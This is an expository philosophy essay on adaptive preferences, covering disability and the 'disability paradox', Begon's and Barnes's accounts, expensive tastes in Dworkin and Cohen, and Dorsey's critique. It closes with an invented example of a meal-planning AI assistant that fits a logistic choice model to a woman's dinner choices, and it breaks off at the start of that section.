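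Most monks eat enough and so don't meet the first condition. Extreme ascetics such as Simeon Stylites are harder cases. Simeon, a shepherd's son, lived on a pillar in Syria for more than thirty years in the fifth century. His way of life was plainly bad for his body, and he may well have grown up poor. The third condition could exempt him, because Khader does not count his preference as inappropriately adaptive if he would still have chosen the pillar after examining that preference and experiencing better conditions.

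Weimer asks what justifies this exemption. If a preference is a problem because it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it is just as much of a problem when the person would keep it given better options. Simeon's legs would have suffered equally whether or not he would have kept his preference. Khader says that a preference the person would keep given better options is *really* theirs. Weimer replies that this is a claim about autonomy, which Khader's theory is supposed to avoid.

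Khader might explain the exemption in terms of flourishing by saying that choosing for oneself is part of a good life. Weimer accepts that it may be one of the valuable things in a life, but one valuable thing cannot make a self-destructive preference consistent with basic flourishing. This seems right, since a man who chooses to starve is better off in one respect than a man whom others starve, but he is still starving. Khader therefore has to either give up the exemption and accept that outsiders should try to change Simeon's preference, or accept that autonomy matters in its own right.

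The autonomy Weimer has in mind consists in deliberating about whether to hold a preference. He points out that a brainwashed person may be able to reflect on a preference, or on how to satisfy it, but cannot seriously consider holding a different one. The deliberation need not end in a conscious decision, since someone may get a sense of her options and drift towards one. A novice who thought seriously about marrying and gradually lost interest would meet this standard, but a slave who had never been able to imagine another life would not.

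### Two mixed definitions

Weimer thinks a theory of adaptive preferences should respect people's agency and be an effective political tool. He thinks a theory based only on autonomy does poorly as a political tool because it leaves out whether a preference harms the person who holds it. This is his first objection to Terlazzo's account, which would count the preference of the farmer's son in the one-crop village as adaptive even if he were healthy and prosperous. Weimer therefore proposes that a preference is adaptive, in the sense that deserves social scrutiny, only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing *and* the person does not hold it autonomously.

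He gives two versions of this mixed definition, which differ in what they require for autonomy:

- In the first version, a person must have had alternatives that she recognised, could seriously consider, and that were genuinely valuable.
- In the second, she must have had alternatives that she recognised and could seriously consider, whatever anyone else thinks of their value.

The second version reflects his other objection to Terlazzo, that it is a conceptual and moral mistake to make a person's autonomy depend on the value of her options. If a preference becomes hers because she deliberated between live alternatives, it is hard to see why other people's opinion of those alternatives should matter.

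Weimer's example is a clinically depressed man who prefers not to seek help. If the only alternatives he can take seriously are drinking heavily and cutting himself off from his friends, his preference is adaptive on the first version, because it is bad for him and none of those alternatives has any value. On the second version, the same preference is authentically his, and other people should not subject it to social scrutiny, even if they think all his options are worthless. If his illness had left him unable to take any alternative seriously, his preference would be adaptive on both versions.

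Weimer believes that the first version works well politically but does poorly at respecting agency, and that the opposite is true of the second. He prefers the second because he thinks respect for agency should come first. Both versions rely on an account of flourishing that the man may reject. But under the second, other people's view of what is good for him matters only if he had no live alternatives, which is when there is least reason to think his preference came from his own thinking.

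The second version misses important cases that the first one captures. Imagine a slave who seriously considered running away, stayed because he knew the owner's dogs would probably catch him, and over the years lost the wish to be free. Under the second version, his contentment counts as his own because he recognised an alternative and took it seriously. The first version would count it as adaptive, since an escape that would probably end in capture was not a valuable option. The second version would also let an owner protect a slave's contentment from criticism just by making sure the slave had considered an awful alternative.

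Weimer has a partial reply. Many people who weigh up terrible options have settled for second best without changing what they want, as Narayan's women may have done with the parts of seclusion they dislike. Their deeper wishes are consistent with flourishing and need no scrutiny. But this reply doesn't cover the slave who really has stopped wanting freedom. Weimer could still demand his release, since slavery is unjust whatever the slave thinks of it, but the second version would give no grounds for discounting his statement that slavery suits him.

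## Disabled people who are satisfied with their lives

A slave's contentment is poor evidence about slavery, because his owner has taken away the freedom he says he can do without. Many disabled people say they are content with lives that others would dread, and listeners often discount this too, even when nobody has wronged the speaker. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* describes a 2021 survey in which 82.4 per cent of 714 practising physicians in the United States said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. Disabled people generally call their own quality of life good or excellent, and rate it about as highly as non-disabled people rate theirs, or slightly lower.

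Researchers call this gap the disability paradox, a name that goes back to a 1999 study in which Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3 per cent of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as excellent or good. That is more than most people would expect, though nearly half did not describe it that way.

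The gap is wider for spinal cord injuries. *Surrogate Wars* reports that only 18 per cent of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe injury, while 92 per cent of patients who had one were glad. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out patients who had died, including any who had refused treatment. But the physicians' guesses matter because doctors act on them. Melvileen Klein told a Texas legislative hearing about a hospital ethics committee that met to decide whether to withdraw her mother's life-sustaining treatment. The physician chairing the committee thought five simple questions would settle it, and the first was whether her mother could feed herself.

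*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* concludes from earlier research that the gap cannot be mainly due to disabled people exaggerating or meaning something different by "very good". Healthy people who imagine a disability tend to think only about what would change, and they underestimate how far people adapt. *A Matter of Taste?*, on people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with feeding tubes, proposes that people asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience, without weighing them against the bad or comparing their lives with how they lived before. If so, a high rating does not express a preference between two lives.

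### Contentment without a change of preference

Enoch used patients with colostomies as an example of people who adjust emotionally without changing their ranking. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed such patients for six months after surgery and compared those whose operation was permanent with those whose surgeons might later reverse it. The researchers could not assign patients to the groups at random, but whether a colostomy is reversible depends mostly on anatomy. Of the 71 patients, 30 had a permanent colostomy, or a similar operation on the small intestine, and 41 had a temporary one. The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

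| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, temporary | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, temporary | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms, but only the permanent patients became happier. The decline among the temporary patients could have been due to chance, though the difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant on both measures. Smith and colleagues suggest that hope may make it harder to adapt, since people may not try to accept a loss they expect to be brief.

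Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end of the study. Thirteen of the temporary patients had had their operations reversed by the last survey, so the researchers left out their later scores. The rest were still waiting for a reversal, perhaps because of complications, and this may explain some of their dissatisfaction. Other evidence suggests that adaptation has limits. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve considerably but reported little improvement.

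Smith and colleagues did not measure which condition the patients preferred. They assume that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one, and Loewenstein says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism* that you would never recommend a permanent colostomy when a temporary one will work. Smith and colleagues also dropped the satisfaction scale item that comes closest to asking about a preference, "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing", because they thought it would have a special meaning for newly disabled people. A patient could agree more strongly with the other items each month and still disagree with that one.

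Such a patient has no adaptive preference to discount, because being satisfied with life with a colostomy is not the same as preferring to have one. An official who mistook her satisfaction for a preference would wrongly conclude that surgeons should make every colostomy permanent.

Other disabled people prefer their lives as they are. As the philosopher Jessica Begon notes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, many refuse cures, defend the right to have disabled children and march in Disability Pride parades. Some Deaf people (the capital letter marks membership of a signing community) would turn down a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a form of hearing. They prefer their lives to hearing ones, and many formed that preference when hearing was not available to them. Their preferences may therefore be adaptive in the working sense, and the dispute is about whether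 they are defective.

### Barnes's circularity argument

In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) objects to how the capability approach treats disabled people who are satisfied with their lives. On her reading, the approach regards a physical disability as the absence of one or more basic goods, such as bodily health, so a disabled life cannot be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. Nussbaum's test discounts a habituated preference to go without something on her list of capabilities. Under that test, if a woman says she is glad to be disabled, her preference is unreliable, and her listeners can treat it as a way of coping with misfortune.

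But her testimony was about whether disability is a misfortune. Suppose one person claims that deafness makes a life worse, and another introduces him to Deaf people who say it does not. The first replies that their preferences are adaptive. If his reason is that they prefer something bad, he has assumed what he set out to show, and no testimony from Deaf people could count against him. Barnes defends the "mere-difference" view, on which being disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. Her argument requires only that this view be a serious possibility, not that it be true. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2016), most philosophical discussions of well-being until the previous decade simply treated disabilities as conditions that reduced it.

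The argument is strongest against definitions that depend on what a preference is for. Elster's and Colburn's definitions do not depend on this. A Deaf man may prefer his life because he loves his language and his friends, and this can be true even if he knows how he came to hold the preference. Begon notes that disabled people's preferences are often coherent in this way, so Colburn's test cannot be used to dismiss them. Bruckner would ask whether the man endorses his preference on reflection, and Enoch would ask whether an injustice shaped it. All of these tests can be applied without assuming that deafness is bad.

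The assumption can return when people apply the tests, because observers seldom investigate a preference that they share. A hearing man who would hate to be deaf probably knew very little about Deaf life when he formed that preference, and he may not know how much of it comes from fears he picked up as a child. If only the Deaf man has to explain where his preference came from, observers have picked him out because of what he prefers. The same problem arises for mixed definitions such as Khader's, which asks whether a preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing and whether the person formed it under bad conditions. An observer who counts deafness itself as contrary to flourishing or as a bad condition begs the question, but one who counts only poverty or poor schooling does not.

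The argument doesn't protect every preference that outsiders think bad. The woman who eats last could also object that outsiders assume hunger is a harm. But they can show that it is without dismissing her testimony, because a doctor can measure her malnutrition, and the villagers near Mahabubnagar themselves demanded clean water after a government programme had reached them. Anyone who wants to discount a disabled person's preference needs similar independent evidence, which will differ from one condition to another. Many people in chronic pain badly want to be rid of it, and their testimony counts as much as that of the Deaf man who doesn't want an implant.

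### Barnes's own tests

According to Begon's summary, Barnes proposes that we should trust preferences that arise from intrinsic features, facts about who a person is, and may distrust those that arise from extrinsic influences, especially wrongs and social distortions. A gay man's preference for his own sexuality is reliable even if prejudice makes his life harder, while a kidnap victim's attachment to her captor is not. Barnes counts disability as intrinsic, so by her test a disabled person's preference for being disabled deserves the same trust as the gay man's preference.

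Begon finds the distinction misleading. What a deaf person wants may be affected by being unable to hear, which is a fact about the body, and also by being unable to find work because employers will not hire an interpreter, which is not. In 2016 Barnes proposed another test, which counts a preference as unreliable if it is clearly disconnected from the rest of a person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This works well for the case of a battered woman who says she wants to stay but lives in fear. Begon objects that a woman who has absorbed everyday sexism may feel no such conflict, and that people can be anxious about things they sincerely want, as many new parents are.

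### What a person had the chance to try

Begon replies to Barnes mainly in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), which distinguishes two ways a preference can be unreliable. A *well-being adaptive* preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests, while a *justice adaptive* preference is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, since he would be better off with the grapes but nobody owes them to him.

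In a survey that Sen used, taken in India in 1944 after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although the widows suffered more malnutrition. Some of these widows may have been rational. If a woman cares more about feeding her children than herself, and expects them to look after her later, going hungry may serve her interests as well as any other option she has. Her satisfaction would still not justify giving widowers priority for medical care.

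For Begon, a preference is justice adaptive if the person formed it without having had the relevant central capabilities up to the threshold. She is mostly concerned with preferences used as evidence for what belongs on the list of central capabilities. A celibate monk who gives up sex but thinks it worthwhile does not challenge the list, but an asexual person who lives well without sex and concludes that a good life does not require the opportunity for it does. Begon asks when such a challenge should count. Unlike Nussbaum, she requires only that the person have had the chance to use the capability they reject.

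### The Deaf signer and the implant

When a Deaf man would rather live in a signing community than have an implant, Begon first asks which central capability, if any, he is rejecting. Nussbaum's list includes the use of the senses, but Begon sees no reason why this should mean all five. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, described a world of touch that gave her a sense of power and beauty. The man gives up hearing, and with it music, but Begon does not think justice entitles anyone to either. His preference for a life without music might still be well-being adaptive if he would like music and has talked himself out of wanting it, though Begon points out that the musical tastes of hearing people may be no more reliable.

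The next step is to find out whether he has the capabilities on the list. If his school taught in sign language, and he can work, vote and make friends, he is above the threshold, and his preference counts like anyone else's. If his teachers spent his school years on lip-reading at the expense of everything else, and employers then turned him away, he is below it. If he has concluded that meaningful work is not important to a decent life, that preference is justice adaptive, and nobody should use it to show that he, or anyone else, is not owed the opportunity for such work. His preference for signing still counts, because it does not reject anything he was denied.

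Begon accepts the awkward consequence that deaf people would have no claim in justice to an implant if society removed every barrier they face. Even a deaf person who longed to hear would get no help. She compares this person to someone who is unhappy about being ugly, whom the state does not compensate either. She adds in a note that removing bias is so difficult in practice that governments may always have to offer compensation, such as implants.

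Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, since no change in society would restore what they take away. If a paralysed man insists that mobility is not essential to flourishing, Begon counts his preference as justice adaptive. She says his experience is too unusual to justify rejecting a capability that everyone else considers central, but she does not call him irrational, or even wrong about his own life. She thinks hardly anyone holds his view.

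Begon's test requires people to have had a capability before they can dismiss it, but it doesn't require those who call it essential to have lived without it. A man who has lived well without walking knows something relevant that most of the people who wrote the list of capabilities do not. The test therefore reduces the circularity that Barnes found but doesn't remove it, because other people have already agreed on which capabilities a person must have had before their disagreement counts.

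In her later chapter, Begon reduces the problem by describing capabilities more abstractly. If the entitlement is to mobility, a paraplegic man who sees no need to walk is not rejecting it, provided he can get around. Begon also separates cases that call for different remedies. A disabled woman may refuse to go to a university that treats people like her badly, though she would go to a better one. Her choice is then unreliable as evidence but her preference is not, and changing the university would be enough. If she has come to believe that higher education is not for people like her, she may also need to talk it over and see others succeed. Or she may know that she now puts hobbies before a career because of employers' prejudice. This is deliberate character planning, but Begon no longer thinks that makes it autonomous, since the woman had no acceptable alternative.

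Begon concludes that no single account of adaptive preferences serves every purpose. She develops this approach in her book *Disability through the Lens of Justice* (2023), where she argues that justice should be concerned with the lives people can lead and not with whether their bodies and minds function typically.

### Before and after a transformative experience

Suppose a woman loses her hearing at thirty, when no hospital near her offers implants. She learns to sign, joins a Deaf community and marries a Deaf man. At forty she finds out that implants are now available, but she doesn't want one. Her experience was transformative in the philosopher L. A. Paul's sense, because she could not have known in advance what it would be like and it changed what she cares about.

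Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference with this kind of history can be both good and bad for the person who holds it. It can be good for the woman at forty, because the signing life now suits her better than the life she might otherwise have had. Yet at thirty she might have been better off with a different transformative experience, such as getting an implant and learning to live with it. Losing her hearing had already made it impossible to go on as before, so the comparison is between two ways of changing. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended accounts of well-being. This is easiest to see if well-being depends on getting what one wants, but it is plausible on other accounts too. For example, if friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, it matters that the woman's closest friends now talk to her in sign.

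How people rate life with a colostomy can depend on whether they still have one. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had the operation reversed. Although both groups had lived with a colostomy, former patients rated the condition lower than current patients did. The current patients may have adapted to it, or the former patients may remember it as worse than it was, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone which group is right.

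Terlazzo's claim about the earlier standpoint is only that the other life *might* have been better. Deciding whether it would have been requires comparing a good signing life with a good life with an implant, which raises again the question that Barnes accused her opponents of begging. If deafness is a mere difference, the woman of thirty may have had nothing to regret.

A definition that gives a single verdict on the woman's preference has to be based on one of these standpoints, and the right one depends on what the verdict is for. A doctor judging whether an implant would be good for her now should use the later standpoint, because the operation would help or harm her as she is at forty. A health service deciding whether to offer implants to people who have just lost their hearing should use the earlier one, and her contentment is not a reason to deny them the choice.

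How her preference changed bears on whether she should have had other options at thirty, but tests of history tend to use it to discount what she wants at forty. Enoch partly avoids this mistake by letting a person make a preference her own later, and Bruckner avoids it by asking what she would endorse now. Nussbaum's test gives the same answer at both ages, so it can't account for a life becoming better for someone because she has changed.

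The problem with the later standpoint is that a thorough enough transformation could make almost any life suit the person living it, even a slave's. Begon's distinction limits this problem. Even if a slave has changed so much that freedom would be a burden to him, he is still entitled to be released, and the change affects how to help him afterwards.

Neither standpoint helps parents decide whether a deaf infant should have an implant. The child has no earlier preferences to consult, and may well grow up to endorse whichever life the parents choose. In a companion paper, Barnes (2009) denies that her view of disability would make it permissible to cause a disability or to withhold medical treatment for one. So the parents cannot decide just by calling deafness a mere difference or predicting that the child will be content. They need other evidence, such as how well the local schools teach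 in sign language and whether a child with an implant could also learn to sign.

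## Wanting what is out of reach, and expensive tastes

The woman who lost her hearing at thirty came to prefer the life that was open to her. Other people want something all the more because they cannot have it. Elster calls these preferences counteradaptive and gives the example of a person who prefers the country when he is in town and the town when he is in the country. As with the fox in the fable, the feasible set changes what this person wants, but it makes him want what he cannot have, whereas the fox turns against it.

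The example is a little loose, because a man who can catch a train has both places in his feasible set. He may also just tire of wherever he has been for a while. In a clearer case, only his options would change. Suppose that a landslide blocks the only road out of town and he starts to long for the country, but he loses interest when the road reopens. Boredom with the town cannot explain why he loses interest, because he is still there.

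The working definition of an adaptive preference covers both the fox and the townsman, but Bruckner's phrase about preferences brought into line with the feasible options covers only the fox.

### Is it the same fault?

Elster's formal condition about reversed rankings rules out both preferences, since the townsman's ranking reverses whenever the road closes or opens. But Colburn notes that Elster treats counteradaptive preferences as a problem, though not necessarily for the same reason. There is some reason to expect a different one, since the drive that Elster describes relieves frustration, while the townsman's longing creates it. Elster also worried that people who have adapted will seem satisfied with too little, but the townsman is not content, so nobody could cite his contentment to defend the way he lives.

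The townsman also passes one of Elster's indirect checks for adaptation, because he wants things he cannot have. But this does not show that his wants are his own, since he would drop each one as soon as he could satisfy it.

Other procedural tests pass some counteradaptive preferences and fail others, as they do with adaptive ones. The townsman fails Colburn's test of covert influence if he says that he needs country air for his lungs and could not go on saying so once he knew the real cause of his preference. But many people cheerfully admit that they always want to be somewhere else and go on wanting it, so they pass. Bruckner would ask the townsman to reflect on his preference and its origin, and if he knows that he will want to come back as soon as he arrives, he has a good reason not to endorse the preference.

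Enoch's diagnosis of irrationality seems to apply more strongly to the townsman than to the student who gave up music. Being out of reach is no evidence that a thing is good, just as it is no evidence that grapes are sour. But the student gained some relief when her ranking changed, whereas the townsman's new preference only makes him restless.

Enoch's test of injustice gives an odd result when an injustice strengthens a desire. Suppose a father unjustly keeps his daughter out of school, and being forbidden to go makes her want an education much more than she otherwise would have. An injustice towards her has shaped her preference, and it is hard to call its influence tangential. The test therefore seems to imply that her wish to learn is not fully her own, at least until she has thought it over and endorsed it. That is the wrong verdict if it weakens her claim to go to school. The amendment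 considered earlier avoids the problem, since it counts adaptation as creating a deficit only when it makes a person want *less* of what others wrongly denied her.

Under a substantive definition, neither the cause nor its direction matters. Town and country can both be good places to live, so Nussbaum's test gives no reason to discount either of the townsman's preferences. The girl's wish for school counts because Nussbaum considers education good, however the girl came to want it. If a teenager smokes because his parents have forbidden it, the objection is that smoking harms him, which would be equally true if he had started out of boredom.

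A substantive theorist misses a practical problem with the townsman's preference. An official who tried to help by giving him what he wants would have to move him back and forth for ever, and she couldn't learn from any list of basic goods why this wasn't working. She would need to know how his preference responds to his options.

### What makes a taste expensive

Counteradaptive preferences tend to be costly to satisfy, because price often puts things out of reach. But expensive tastes mostly develop through access to expensive things. A person usually has to be able to get good wine for some time before she finds that she cannot enjoy ordinary wine.

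The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about independent reflection) used such tastes to ask what egalitarians should want to make equal. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy father drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes for a political career, which takes a lot of money, one is a sculptor who works in costly materials, and one is a poet with humble needs. If the father wants them to have equal welfare (roughly, equal satisfaction with their lives), he will leave them unequal shares. If he wants them to have equal resources, and they already have about the same wealth, he may divide the money equally.

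Most people think the blind child has a fair claim to more and the playboy does not, and Dworkin places the sculptor and the politician somewhere in between. The playboy poses a problem for equality of welfare because someone with "champagne tastes" needs more money than a beer drinker to be equally satisfied. The poet poses the same problem in reverse, since equality of welfare would have the father leave her less than her siblings because she asks for so little.

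In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) defines one person's taste as more expensive than another's if it takes more resources to bring the first person to a given level of enjoyment or, on a different view of welfare, of preference satisfaction. The definition applies however the person acquired the taste, and whether or not its object is a luxury. People who feel the cold badly, and need thick sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else, have an expensive taste in this sense.

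A taste can also become expensive without any change in the person who has it. Cohen describes Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing and can easily afford it. If the price of film fell and the price of fishing permits rose, they would change places without either wanting anything new. With an adaptive preference, the person's own ranking changes.

### Who should pay

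Dworkin's character Louis has taught himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin and Cohen would both refuse him extra money. Dworkin argues that Louis would be asking for more than his fair share, and that we must settle what counts as fair without looking at how much welfare people get from their shares. Cohen refuses because Louis chose to develop the taste. He thinks egalitarians should compensate people for disadvantages they cannot reasonably be held responsible for, so he would subsidise Paul's photography, assuming Paul could not help hating fishing.

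Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, which are tastes that a person wishes he did not have, and treats them as a kind of handicap. The exception resembles Frankfurt's condition about second-order desires and has similar problems. Cohen points out that some people with cravings never reflect enough to wish them away, and it seems unfair to help them less for that reason. Someone who loves a kind of music that is hard to obtain may not want to lose this taste, and may regret only that it is so expensive. If he does disown the taste but still has it, he probably cannot help having it, and Cohen thinks that is the real reason to help him.

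It is often hard to say who is responsible for a taste. The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens help form their own preferences and so must bear the cost of expensive ones. Elsewhere he argued against rewarding effort, partly because people's abilities and circumstances influence how hard they try. Cohen asks why people who are only partly responsible for their effort should be wholly responsible for their tastes. The question matters just as much for cheap tastes, since a woman who grew up poor did not choose to need little.

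*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* explains that Cohen later came to think society should compensate people for some chosen expensive tastes, namely those that rest on a judgement of value, because it is unreasonable to expect someone not to develop a taste for what she thinks worthwhile. The main tastes that still get no compensation are chosen ones that don't rest on such a judgement. The paper objects that there is no morally relevant difference between these two kinds of chosen taste, so his position is either implausible or nearly the same as equality of welfare.

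### Dividing 80 units

In an invented example, two cousins, Marta and Piers, are to share 80 units of income. Marta grew up with little and has cheap tastes, so she reaches a certain level of satisfaction with 20 units. Piers grew up with plenty and has expensive tastes, so he needs 60 to reach the same level. If satisfaction rises in proportion to income, an executor who wants them to be equally satisfied must give Marta 20 and Piers 60.

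Marta and Piers have both adapted in the broad sense, since each learned to want roughly what was available. The executor may therefore suspect Marta's preference, Piers's, or both, but to discount a preference he needs something to put in its place. Suppose he uses 40 units, his estimate of what a person with an ordinary upbringing would need, and divides the money in proportion to the two needs.

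| Whose preference the executor discounts | Needs he uses (Marta, Piers) | Marta gets | Piers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20, 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Only Marta's | 40, 60 | 32 | 48 |
| Only Piers's | 20, 40 | 26⅔ | 53⅓ |
| Both | 40, 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the executor discounts only Marta's preference, the needs add up to 100, so the 80 units cover four-fifths of each person's needs. If he discounts only Piers's, the needs add up to 60, so the 80 units are a third more than enough. Piers then gets twice as much as Marta, because her share is still based on her low figure. The result also depends heavily on the executor's estimate of an ordinary person's needs. If he had put them at 30 instead of 40, these two divisions would have swapped places. Discounting both preferences gives an equal split whatever the estimate, as long as he uses the same one for both people.

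If 20 units left Marta below the threshold for, say, health or education, Nussbaum would discount her preference but not Piers's, because his wish for more is not a habituated preference to go without anything on the list. To discount Marta's preference, Khader would also need some reason to think that she might change her mind in better conditions. Neither of them would then use the executor's formula. If reaching every threshold took 35 units where Marta lives, Nussbaum would want her to have at least 35, which is more than the 32 in the table. If 20 units were enough, Nussbaum would have no reason to discount either preference.

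If Marta's poverty was an injustice to her, Enoch would also discount her preference but not Piers's. Suppose Piers's father got rich by cheating Marta's father. Piers's taste then has an injustice in its history too, but nobody wronged Piers, so in a typical case Enoch would find no deficit in it. Marta may be entitled to some of the money because of the fraud, whether or not Piers's love of good wine is really his.

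On Colburn's test, the executor could end up discounting only Piers's preference. Marta may have trained herself to live simply and know exactly why she did, while Piers may want champagne because of advertisements flashed too briefly for him to see. Anyone who uses a test of hidden causes has to investigate both cousins, because the numbers don't record how their preferences formed.

Cohen might also refuse to pay for Piers's taste if Piers, like Louis, had set out to acquire it. His reason would be that Marta should not have to pay for it. Cohen would not be discounting the preference as poor evidence of what is good for Piers, who may be quite right that he would be miserable on 40 units.

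Elster's formal condition may lead the executor to discount both cousins' preferences, if each cousin's ranking would reverse with the other's options. On Bruckner's criterion he would discount neither, provided that both cousins would endorse their preferences on reflection. Dworkin's equality of resources would point to an equal split without discounting either preference, because it does not divide money according to satisfaction.

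Cohen's treatment of people with cheap tastes is harder to apply to Marta. He discusses Jude, who began with very modest desires but came to want to see bullfights after reading Hemingway. Jude now needs more than he used to but still less than other people, and Cohen calls his tastes "cheap expensive tastes". Cohen would let him have the money to travel to Spain, but also thinks Jude could reasonably accept somewhat less than the normal income because he gets so much welfare out of what he has. That seems fair to a man with a lucky temperament, but less fair to Marta if she gets by on little because she adapted to poverty.

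Cohen can avoid the unfair result because he counts lack of resources as a disadvantage separate from lack of welfare. His example is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happy by any standard but should still have a wheelchair. Marta could likewise have a claim to more than 20 units however contented she is, and nobody would need to show that her contentment was defective or ask how it came about.

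### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dorsey thinks this is true of adaptive preferences generally. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), he takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Philosophers normally let preferences matter to a person's good, morality and political justice, then revise their theories to make exceptions for adaptive ones. Dorsey thinks this focus on adaptation is a mistake.

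According to the argument, each proposed explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences faces a dilemma. If the fault is just that the person adapted, then the student who gave up music has a faulty preference, and so does almost everyone else, which is implausible. If the fault is something more, such as a hidden cause or hunger, then a preference with that fault would be just as bad if the person had never adapted.

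Substantive definitions look especially vulnerable because they can identify a preference as bad without showing that it is an adaptation. A doctor can tell that the woman who eats last is malnourished without knowing anything about her childhood. Pettigrew's badly brought-up men acquired rotten values with every option open to them, so their bad preferences were not adaptations to a lack of options.

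Nussbaum can accept nearly all of this. She already thinks it is fine to adapt to the impossibility of singing leading roles at the opera, and that what matters is which things people stop wanting. But she still needs adaptation to explain why people disagree with her. If she says that clean water matters, she has to explain why the women near Mahabubnagar did not complain about lacking it. They asked for clean water themselves once a government programme had reached them, which suggests that they had only got used to doing without it, rather than that they knew something she did not. Dorsey could reply that adaptation explains their mistake but is not what makes it a mistake. He would be right, though there is still reason to ask about adaptation before deciding whose testimony to trust.

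Dorsey's argument is a bigger problem for Khader, because her definition includes a condition about history. The wrestler who starves himself is as hungry as the woman who eats last, so it is hard to see why only the woman's preference should count as defective. The best answer is that Khader is writing for development agencies. The woman's history suggests that her hunger might end if conditions in her village improved, whereas the wrestler's conditions are already good. On this answer, the harm is the same in both cases, and history helps an agency decide what to do about it.

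Procedural definitions face the same dilemma. The cinema-goer fails Colburn's test even though his wish for ice cream had nothing to do with his range of options, while a person who adapts knowingly can pass. Enoch's bully, whose captors condition him to be kind, has a deficit without having adapted to a lack of options. If what matters is hidden causes or injustice, Dorsey can say that these also occur without adaptation.

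Eftekhari's reply, which traces the error to unavailability itself, is a better defence. The townsman's case strengthens it because he makes the same error in the opposite direction, so the error is not specific to accepting one's lot. But the reply does not cover troubling cases in which people adapt without making the error.

Adaptation matters in its own right for one use of a preference: judging whether the available options are fair or good enough. A preference that depends on those options is poor evidence for that judgment, as in the case of Pettigrew's unmarried woman and the marriage ban. The same applies to counteradaptive preferences, so the townsman's longing for the country when the road closes is a poor argument for building a second road.

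Dorsey might answer that the general fault is using evidence that depends on what we are judging, and that adaptation is just an instance of it. That is true, but when we are judging a set of options, a preference's dependence on those options is exactly what "adaptive" describes. The reply therefore succeeds when we are judging options, but it does not show that an adaptive preference is a bad guide to what would please its holder now.

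The executor's problem is of this kind. If he gives Marta 20 units and Piers 60 because that is what each needs to be satisfied, his division reflects the incomes they grew up with. If their parents had changed places, he would have given Marta the 60. That is a reason to set aside both figures when he decides what is fair, even though most definitions of a defective adaptive preference would not cover Piers's preference. But Piers will still find it hard to live on 40 units, and the executor might reasonably give him a year or two to get used to it.

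## An AI assistant that learns from the woman who eats last

The executor who divided the money between Marta and Piers could have asked each cousin how they came to want so little or so much. Many AI systems have only people's choices as evidence. A preference learner is a system that estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. Chatbot developers use one kind. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

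In this invented example, a meal-planning assistant runs on the phone of a woman like the one Khader describes, who goes without enough food so that her husband can have more than he needs. Every evening the assistant offers her two ways of serving the same dinner: "husband first", in which he gets most of the fish and she eats what is left, and "equal shares". She picks husband first on 90 of 100 evenings. The assistant has to decide which plan to make its default.

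### From ninety choices to a number

Preference learners commonly use a logistic choice model. It assumes that a person gives each option a value, and that she usually but not always picks the option with the higher value. The wider the gap between the two values, the more consistently she picks the better one. If g is the value of husband first minus the value of equal shares, the model is:

P(husband first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

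A gap of zero makes the two plans equally likely. Here the probability is 0.9, so the odds are 9 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. With only 100 evenings, the estimate is rough, and the true gap could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 2.9.

The logistic model is the two-option case of what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in AI alignment. The general version also has a "rationality parameter", which ranges from zero (random choice) to infinity (always picking the best option). Its value in the calculation above is 1.

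The figure of 2.2 is just another way of writing "90 times in 100". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we can always fit someone's behaviour perfectly by defining the value of each option as the logarithm of how often she chooses it. Here the logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.1 and the logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the difference is again 2.2.

The choices also determine only the difference between the two values. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, unless we already know the reward for one reference option. The assistant can therefore give "husband first" a value of 0, which puts "equal shares" at −2.2.

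### Three explanations of the same choices

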